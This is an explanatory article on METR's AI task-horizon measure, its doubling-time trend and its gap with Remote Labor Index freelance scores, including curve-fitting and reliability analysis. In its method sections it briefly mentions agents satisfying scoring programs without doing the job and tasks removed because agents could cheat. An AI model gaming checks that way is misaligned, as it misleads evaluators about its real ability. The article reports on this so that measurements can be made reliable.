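# Why AI agents' task horizons double every few months while they still fail most realistic projects

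## Two measurements that seem to disagree

An AI agent is a language model connected to a computer, so that it can run commands, edit files and browse the web through many steps without a person directing each one. Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to how much work an agent can take on. Scores on different tests have no common unit, and new models reach top scores so quickly that hardly any test can compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), proposed using human working time as the unit. An agent's task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the agent completes at a stated success rate.

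The task horizon has grown exponentially since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, at a 50% success rate on tasks with checkable answers.

Agents look much less capable on a second measurement, the Remote Labor Index. It tests them on whole freelance projects that someone once paid for, and counts a success only when the result would satisfy a client. Half of the projects took a professional less than 12 hours. The best agent on the index's leaderboard fails about five in every six projects.

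### How METR builds a task horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, originally 170 from three sources: 66 tiny tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 software tasks of between a minute and 30 hours from a set called HCAST, and 7 machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. In one of the tiny tasks, the agent identifies which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person 9 minutes. Writing a script that converts data between two formats, after working out the conversion rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing stock-trading strategies thirtyfold by writing custom code for graphics chips. All the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and a program checks whether the agent has met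 them (automatic scoring).

METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The November update added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

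METR then measures how long each task takes a person. It hires contractors, whom it calls baseliners, and asks them to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. The original study used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's baseline time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. METR had no human attempts for 21 of the tasks, so its researchers estimated those times.

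The baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they have about five years of relevant experience on average. However, they have no prior experience with the project they are given. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of its running results, compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor.

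That choice changes how much work an "hour" represents. Kwa and colleagues had contractors make a small set of real fixes to METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that code. The agents' success rates matched predictions based on the contractors' times but fell below those based on the maintainers' times. In that small sample, a job that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

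METR's averages leave out failed human attempts, and on the two collections with longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, includes the failures, which raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one baseliner and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon in hours is therefore a rough figure, even apart from the question of what it means for real work.

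Then the agents attempt the same tasks. METR pairs each model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and runs it about six times on each task (eight in the original study). Each run has a limit on time and on how much text the model may produce. Reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the job. METR counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it sets the pass mark at roughly what a human achieves.

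Last comes the success curve. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability $p$ that the agent completes a task whose baseline time is $t$:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. The fit gives two numbers for each agent, $h$ and $\beta$. When a task's baseline time equals $h$, the expression in brackets is zero and the agent has a 50% chance of success, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and therefore how much shorter the horizon is at 80% success than at 50%.

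METR uses logarithms in its formula because it assumes that equal ratios of human time are equal steps in difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 should be as hard as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by refitting the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time between about 2 and 30 minutes, but that METR's assumption holds fairly well outside that range. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore easier than the chart suggests, and difficulty rises faster for the systems now progressing through tasks that take humans hours.

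### What a 27-hour horizon means

The horizon measures how difficult a task is by the hours a person would need to do it. Many people mistake it for the length of time an agent can work unaided. When agents complete a task, they typically finish several times faster than a person would, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write, run and rewrite.

An agent can also run for a long time without doing a long task. METR points out that an agent that solves a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row has done a one-hour task a thousand times, since a thousand people could have split the work between them. The long tasks METR has in mind are hard to split up this way. A typical one is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault, and the new fault makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

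The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is an average, and an agent's odds can differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a particular job to hand over can't tell from the horizon alone which of these groups it falls into.

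The measurement also becomes less precise at the top of the scale, because long tasks are scarce and people have timed fewer of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The 27-hour figure comes from the newer, harder set of tasks.

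### The Remote Labor Index

For the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI instead started with finished jobs. They advertised on the freelance marketplace Upwork, and 358 freelancers sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each. A smaller number of projects came from other sources, such as digital work that its creators had put online. After several rounds of checking, 240 projects remained.

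Each project has three parts: the brief, the files a worker needs to start, and the finished product that a professional delivered. The professionals also reported how long the work took and what it cost. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of work and about $144,000. The mean project took 28.9 hours and the median 11.5, because a tail of very large jobs, some over 100 hours, raises the mean. The median price was $200. The freelancers reported these times themselves for jobs they had already done, so the times are a looser baseline than METR's timed attempts.

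The work spans 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, product design, video and animation, audio production, game development and data analysis. One client wants a 3D model of their engagement ring with the emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, plus photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold. Another wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only a voiceover recording.

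Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs physical labour or conversation with the client, and work whose results take time to show, such as improving a site's search ranking. They also left out work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end development (the programming behind the visible part of a website), which is close to what METR tests. The two measurements therefore overlap very little in the work they cover, and an agent could be very good at one kind and very bad at the other without the results contradicting each other.

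A human evaluator reads the brief, compares the agent's version with the professional's, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the job they had commissioned. The evaluator marks the agent's work as worse than the professional's and not acceptable, as good and acceptable, or better. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive either of the top two marks. The team first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could meet every requirement on its checklist and still look amateurish, so it chose to judge the work as a whole (holistic judging).

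Three evaluators vote on each result, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, reports 94.4% agreement among them. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because high agreement can arise by chance when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The figure also doesn't show how well evaluators agree on work that is close to acceptable, which matters more as scores rise.

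When the index appeared in October 2025, the top agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The failures at that time were usually obvious. Scale Labs found poor, sometimes "child-like" quality in 46% of failed projects, incomplete work such as truncated videos in 36%, and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 18%. Most of the successes were in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

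Progress was slow at first. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 3.75% and Opus 4.6 reached 4.17%. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.25%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.33%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% (38 projects), the highest result on the leaderboard. Some accounts give 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this earlier figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators had the rest. If Fable 5 had failed every missing project, it would have scored 14.6%.

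Better models account for only part of that jump. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives the usual budget for the summer round as $50, and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. Agents now also had a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The Center says that the critic improves results, but does not separate its effect from that of the newer models. It also concedes that a client would reject all three Fable 5 samples shown in its announcement.

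### Two readings of the same numbers

The headline comparison of a 27-hour horizon with a 16% index score makes agents look slightly worse than they are, because the score is about four months older and belongs to an earlier generation of models. The table avoids this problem by comparing the same model on both measures, using horizons from METR and Cotra and scores from Scale Labs.

| Model | 50% horizon on METR's tasks | Automation rate on the index |
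|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 2 h 17 min | 1.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 h | 3.75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 4.17% |

Opus 4.6 had a horizon about as long as the median freelance project. If METR's curve applied to freelance work, the model should have completed about half of the projects of that length. It completed ten of the 240 projects, and that gap is far too large to explain by imprecision in the horizon.

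Sceptics of fast AI progress conclude that the horizon measures the wrong thing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI forecasts, made an early version of this argument in *The latest AI scaling graph*. He says METR's researchers never claimed that their result applied to tasks in general, but people on social media assumed it did. He thinks software is an especially bad basis for generalising, because developers can produce endless checkable training examples for programming but not for most other work. The generalisation is still popular. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the usual message of posts sharing the chart is that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

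In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam goes further, arguing that any test scored mechanically selects for clearly defined tasks. He also argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing far shorter tasks in real research than the horizon implies. METR's own update gives the sceptics some support. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a job that calls for judgement, its staff found none of the designs useful.

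Others expect these low scores to rise steeply. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, agrees with the sceptics that most valuable work is long, ill-defined and dependent on context, and that current AI is bad at it. But Todd concludes that the horizon trend suggests this is about to change. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, likewise treats the rise on the index from 2.5% to 16.1% as a significant improvement in AI's ability to automate online freelance work.

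The formula above gives this second reading some mathematical support. If the horizon $h$ doubles at regular intervals, success on any fixed task follows an S-shaped curve over time. It stays close to zero for a long while, rises rapidly, then levels off near 100%. At the bottom of the curve, the success rate grows almost exponentially. A score that stays at 2 to 4% for months and then reaches 16% fits that part of the curve, but it also fits a richer set-up combined with one unusually good model. There are too few data points so far to tell these explanations apart.

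The disagreement depends on whether the trend on METR's tasks carries over to other work. METR reports similar exponential trends in several other domains, starting from different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If freelance work is one more such domain, agents are following the same trend there with a delay, and the useful question is how long the delay is. The sceptics' case requires the stronger claim that whatever agents lack on real projects is improving more slowly than the horizon, or hardly at all. The Center for AI Safety found that longer projects on the index are no harder for agents than shorter ones, which fits poorly with the idea of a simple delay.

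Even a perfect score on the index would not show that an agent can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, note that the index's projects are still well defined and fairly self-contained. In a January note on the limits of the horizon, METR (2026) similarly points out that people do most of their months-long work with others, while no task in its own suite requires that. A freelance project that comes with a written brief and all its files is better defined and more self-contained than much other paid work.

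Four differences between the two tests could account for the gap. Clients need a success rate above 50%, real projects are messier than test tasks, a program can't score most real projects, and much of the work is unlike the software tasks METR based its measure on.

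## How fast the horizon has grown, and how certain the rate is

How long those four differences will hold agents back depends partly on how fast the horizon grows. METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from about seven months in March 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026. Most of that drop reflects faster progress since 2024, but changes to METR's tasks also affected the estimate.

### From seven months to 3.6

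In March 2025, METR reported in its first paper on the horizon that the frontier horizon (the longest of any model at the time) had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That figure is an average over the whole period since GPT-2, a 2019 model that could manage only tasks that take people a few seconds at most. It no longer describes current progress, because the horizon has grown about twice as fast in recent years.

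Signs of the faster rate appeared within months of the paper. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), posted in August 2025, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The same post concludes that very fast progress, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by that August, hadn't happened. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

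METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, re-estimated the trend with the enlarged suite of 228 tasks. METR had added 73 tasks. It had also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. It reran only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it used their old horizons to calculate the long-run rate. METR also changed the software it used to run the tests, which made little difference.

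| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (95% interval 162 to 223) | 196 days, using old figures for the three earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two columns cover mostly the same models, yet the doubling time since 2023 is a fifth shorter on the new tasks, at 131 days instead of 165. The new suite made the trend steeper by lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4, at the early end, by 35% and 57%, and raising those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, at the late end, by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so show a slightly different trend. The shorter doubling time therefore reflects the change in tasks more than a change in AI.

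The acceleration within each column is harder to dismiss, because the doubling time since 2024 is about half the long-run figure on both sets of tasks.

A measure that doesn't use human working time shows a similar acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in METR's trend to October 2024, and a 90% acceleration in Epoch's own index to April 2024. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score, so errors in METR's human timings can't have caused its acceleration. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Labs were also relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. These changes may have caused the acceleration, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

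In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that rate the horizon becomes ten times as long each year, compared with three to four times as long at the old seven-month rate. The new estimate is close to the 89 and 109 days that METR had found for the period since 2024, so growth seems to have continued at its recent rate rather than accelerated again.

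Comparing METR's published horizons directly gives a slower rate than one doubling every 3.6 months. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and the highest figure in November was 27 hours, which is little more than one doubling in nine months. At the faster rate, the horizon would have reached almost 70 hours.

The mismatch probably comes from comparing a result on the old suite with one on the new, harder tasks. The 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was near the bottom of its 95% interval, at 5.3 hours, nine months of growth at METR's rate would have brought the frontier to about 30 hours. A slowdown during 2026 would also fit these two numbers, but horizons from different task sets are weak evidence of a slowdown.

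Judged by the new figure from the new tasks, Cotra's January 2026 forecast also looks about right. Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20. In March, after Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours, Cotra had called those forecasts much too conservative.

### The "work week" claim

Some news reports say that AI can now do a week of human work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes this claim to the news site The Information and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of the models, but does not give a success rate or specify the tasks.

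METR's own figure for the best public models is a horizon of up to 27 hours, at a 50% success rate on the new tasks with checkable answers. A 40-hour week is about 50% longer, so "a work week" is most likely a generous rounding. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach 40 hours about two months after METR's report. Agents would still fail half of the tasks of that length, and the figure would not apply to the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement.

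### Why the rate is more certain than the level

METR finds the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the frontier horizon:

$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{d}{D}$$

Here $h$ is a model's 50% horizon, $d$ is its release date in months, $D$ is the doubling time and $a$ sets the height of the line. If all of METR's baseline times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be doubled too, which would add exactly 1 to every $\log_2 h$. The line would move up, but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, would stay the same.

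Several of METR's choices mainly change what an "hour" means in every horizon and hardly change how fast horizons grow. For example, using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the baseline times by about 25%, according to METR's January note on the horizon's limits.

An error affects the doubling time only if it is larger for some task lengths than for others. Even then, the effect is small if the tasks span a wide enough range of lengths. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two but got the shortest ones right, the true range would be about 12 doublings and the doubling time about 8% longer. For the same reason, according to the note, whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the trend.

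The recent rate is less certain because it covers fewer doublings. If the horizon grew from 1 hour to 32 hours in 18 months, it doubled five times, or once every 3.6 months. But if the longest tasks would really take people 16 hours, it doubled only four times, or once every 4.5 months. If they would really take 64 hours, it doubled six times, or once every three months. An error that barely affects the long-run trend could therefore make recent progress look much faster or slower than it was.

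This matters because METR has timed very few people on long tasks. METR acknowledges that only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more had measured human times, while the other 26 had estimates. The original suite had measured times for 6 of its 14 long tasks, so doubling the number of long tasks didn't add any measured times at that length. According to METR's January note, METR researcher Tom Cunningham pointed out that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The November tasks have the same weakness, since Faisal reports that most of their human times are also estimates.

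### Error bars and saturation

METR's error bars show how much a horizon estimate depends on the particular tasks in the suite. METR calculates them by bootstrapping, which means it repeatedly draws random samples from its tasks and runs, refits the success curve to each sample, and records how much the horizon changes. METR says the resulting 95% intervals have usually run from about half the estimate to double it, and have been wider for recent models.

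On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In METR's January note, a researcher reported having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. With the extra tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes and the interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours.

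Running the agents more often on the same tasks would not narrow these intervals much. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent, an agent would get the same result on every run of a task about 60% of the time. In METR's data this happens 83% of the time. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on six different tasks would, and a more precise estimate of the horizon requires more tasks.

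The horizon gets harder to measure as models improve. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. When the agent passes almost everything (saturation), a few long tasks determine the estimate. This is why the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. Cotra says it is really hard to distinguish between capability levels in this range.

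On May 8, 2026, METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours and its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the same update. The record on the old suite also has gaps, because METR doesn't measure every important model. Its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a horizon estimate.

METR also corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% cut equals about one month of growth at the current rate. The doubling times in the table above predate this correction, so the recent ones are probably slightly too short.

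### What two reanalyses mean for extrapolation

METR's calculation treats each human baseline time as exact, even when only one or two people finished the task, or nobody did. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis treats these times as uncertain and carries that uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend. This widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Doubling times change by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons can change by a factor of 2.3.

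Neither error would change a forecast very much. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it shifts the date at which agents reach any given horizon by a little over four months. A 10% error in the doubling time matters less at first, but its effect grows with the length of the forecast. Over five doublings, which would multiply the horizon by 32, it shifts the date by a little under two months.

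The choice of period for estimating the rate matters far more. Five doublings take 18 months at the recent rate and almost three years at the long-run rate. Which rate will apply depends on whether whatever sped up progress in 2024 continues, and precise human timings can't settle that.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. By METR's estimates, the horizon grew from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. About three of the six and a half doublings between them came below 30 minutes. A forecast that extrapolates the average rate since 2023 therefore relies partly on doublings that were easier to achieve than the next ones will be.

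So far, however, growth has not slowed on the harder tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, already past the easy range. Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which works out to a doubling about every 3.7 months. Both horizons have wide error bars, so this is only a rough check, but it does not support the idea that the easy range explains all of the recent speed.

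Other results in the same reanalysis support METR's trend. For the strongest systems, the flexible curve and METR's simpler one are nearly identical, so the easy range has little effect on the latest horizons. Nguyen and Fithian gave each AI system an ability score that they did not convert into hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). Their model doesn't use release dates, so their method can't have created the steady growth. They do not dispute that this growth has been exponential.

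Their main concern is with tasks longer than those METR has tested. Their data end in May 2026 and cover tasks of up to about 30 hours. If one-month tasks are only slightly harder than one-week tasks, a small improvement in AI would lengthen the horizon enormously. If they are much harder, the horizon would stall even while AI kept improving at the same pace. METR assumes in its formula that neither is the case, and checks that rely on the same formula would not reveal an error in that assumption.

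It is also uncertain whether an exponential is the right curve. METR chose it because it fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and without one, small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but there may still be one.

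In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four plausible curves to the newer data from Time Horizon 1.1. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. Even an accurate estimate of the past doubling time therefore doesn't show how long that rate will last, and a forecast several years ahead depends heavily on the choice of curve.

One possible bias could change even the past doubling time, and neither reanalysis can test for it. METR may have timed more skilled people on its harder tasks. They would have finished sooner, making the recorded times for hard tasks too short compared with those for easy ones. The latest models' horizons would then be too low relative to those of earlier models, and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. If less skilled people did the harder tasks, true growth would be slower than the estimate.

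METR says its contractors on software tasks have more experience than those on machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so baseliners' skill varies with the kind of work. This doesn't show whether it also varies with difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian assume that human time means the same thing on every task. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

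## From succeeding half the time to succeeding four times in five

The 3.6-month doubling time is for the 50% horizon, and few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon for each model, which is much shorter. GPT-5 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take them about 25 minutes.

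### How one curve gives both horizons

METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. It reads both horizons off the same success curve, which is easier to use without the logarithms:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

As before, $t$ is the task's baseline time, $h$ the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the slope. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, equal $(h/t)^{\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, a task twice as long has half the odds. If $\beta$ is smaller, the odds fall more slowly and the curve is flatter.

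Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80%, the bracket is $1/0.8 - 1 = 1/4$. The 50% horizon is therefore $4^{1/\beta}$ times as long as the 80% horizon. That ratio is 4 when $\beta$ is 1, about 5 when $\beta$ is 0.87, and about 10 when $\beta$ is 0.6.

The value of a published slope depends on the base of the logarithm. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length on the original tasks. This is equivalent to 0.87 in the formula above, which makes the 50% horizon about five times as long as the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. An agent with a slope of 0.87 and a two-hour 50% horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It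 would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

As long as $\beta$ stays the same from one model to the next, the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, and the 80% horizon reaches any given length $2/\beta$ doubling times after the 50% horizon does. Kwa and colleagues found similar doubling times, 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%.

The table does that for four models. The first pair of horizons comes from Epoch AI, and the next two pairs come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that relays METR's results. The last two rows are METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 before and after METR corrected its curve fitting.

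| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 h | about 15 min | 4 | 14 months | 7 months |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 15 months | 8 months |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 17 months | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, as first published | about 14.5 h | about 1 h | 14 | 27 months | 14 months |
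| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | about 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 10 | 24 months | 12 months |

At the current pace, agents therefore reach an 80% success rate on tasks of a given length about seven months to a year after they reach 50%. This delay is small compared with the gap between METR's tasks and freelance projects.

### Why the gap seems to be widening

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, released a year apart, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. METR tested the two models on different versions of its suite, but if the pattern is real, agents are getting better at occasional impressive successes much faster than at dependable work, and the delay before they can do a task dependably will keep growing.

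Most of the widening probably comes from the curve fitting. The figure of 14.5 hours resulted partly from a mistake. METR's software chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make an agent's results most likely. Until March 3, 2026, it also penalised large values of $\beta$, a common way to avoid extreme estimates (regularisation), but the penalty made all the curves too flat. Opus 4.6's 50% point lay near the long end of the suite, where few tasks constrain the curve. Flattening the curve moved the 50% point to longer tasks and the 80% point to shorter ones. When METR made the penalty negligible, the ratio fell from about 14 to about 10.

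The corrected curve is still very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. A logistic curve implies that a strong agent will almost never fail a task that takes a few seconds, but agents sometimes do. A failure adds three times as much to the log loss when the curve gives it a 0.1% chance as when the curve gives it a 10% chance ($\ln 1000 = 6.9$ against $\ln 10 = 2.3$). The software reduces this loss by fitting a flatter curve, so a few stray failures on trivial tasks can change the estimate for tasks that take hours.

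METR demonstrated this by editing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The edited results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. METR warned in January that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent has improved on very hard tasks, since the curve has only two parameters and its top and bottom can't be fitted separately. In the same note, METR describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought, added to check that the trend didn't depend on the choice of 50%.

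Errors in human completion times flatten the curve too. If METR lists a task at 20 minutes when it really takes an hour, an agent that fails it appears to have failed a short task. METR estimates that four in five human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that four in five of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. To estimate the effect, METR added further random errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no errors. The method is rough, since adding about as much error as the data already contain left Opus 4.6's 50% horizon unchanged in some simulations and raised it by 150% in others.

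METR also tried giving all models the same slope. The next table compares the results for Opus 4.6. Where METR published only the percentage change between methods, the starting horizons are calculated from that percentage.

| How METR fitted Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own slope | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Its own slope, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6 |
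| Slope shared by all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 5 |
| Shared slope, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 5 |
| Its own slope, with every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h | over 2 h | about 4 |

A shared slope assumes the same ratio for every model, so it can't reveal a widening gap, but it does predict results better than separate slopes. When METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted an agent's results on it from the rest, the shared slope gave the smallest errors. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 scoring measures, and the shared slope did best on 11 of them. If models differed much in slope, giving each its own should have improved the predictions, but apparently it mostly adds noise.

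Some of the widening could still be real. Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation tasks, where an agent improves a program's speed or accuracy step by step. On four public RE-Bench tasks, each rated at eight hours, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100%. Without the suite's public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. If a model excels at one kind of long task but still fails various shorter ones, its flat success curve reflects its real abilities. However, four tasks are too few to establish a trend in reliability.

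Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, makes the stronger claim that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Any such comparison depends on whether the curve describes tasks of typical difficulty or averages over all tasks of a given length. The curve for typical tasks is steeper, because the average includes some that are unusually easy or hard, and so it gives a longer 80% horizon. Someone who gives an agent whatever work comes up needs the average.

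A ratio of 5 or 6 is the best supported for now, about the same as in 2025. At that ratio, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed four times in five on tasks of about five hours. If the ratio is really 10, the task length drops to under three hours.

### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler explanation of the success curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

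$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

This would be the case if a long task were a chain of steps, each with the same small risk of failure, and one failed step ruined the whole task. It would also explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

Solving for $t$ gives $t_p = h \cdot \ln p / \ln 0.5$. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. With a seven-month doubling time, Ord calculated that an agent would reach 80% reliability on a task about one year after reaching 50%, 90% after about two years, and 99% after about four. A 3.6-month doubling time would roughly halve those delays.

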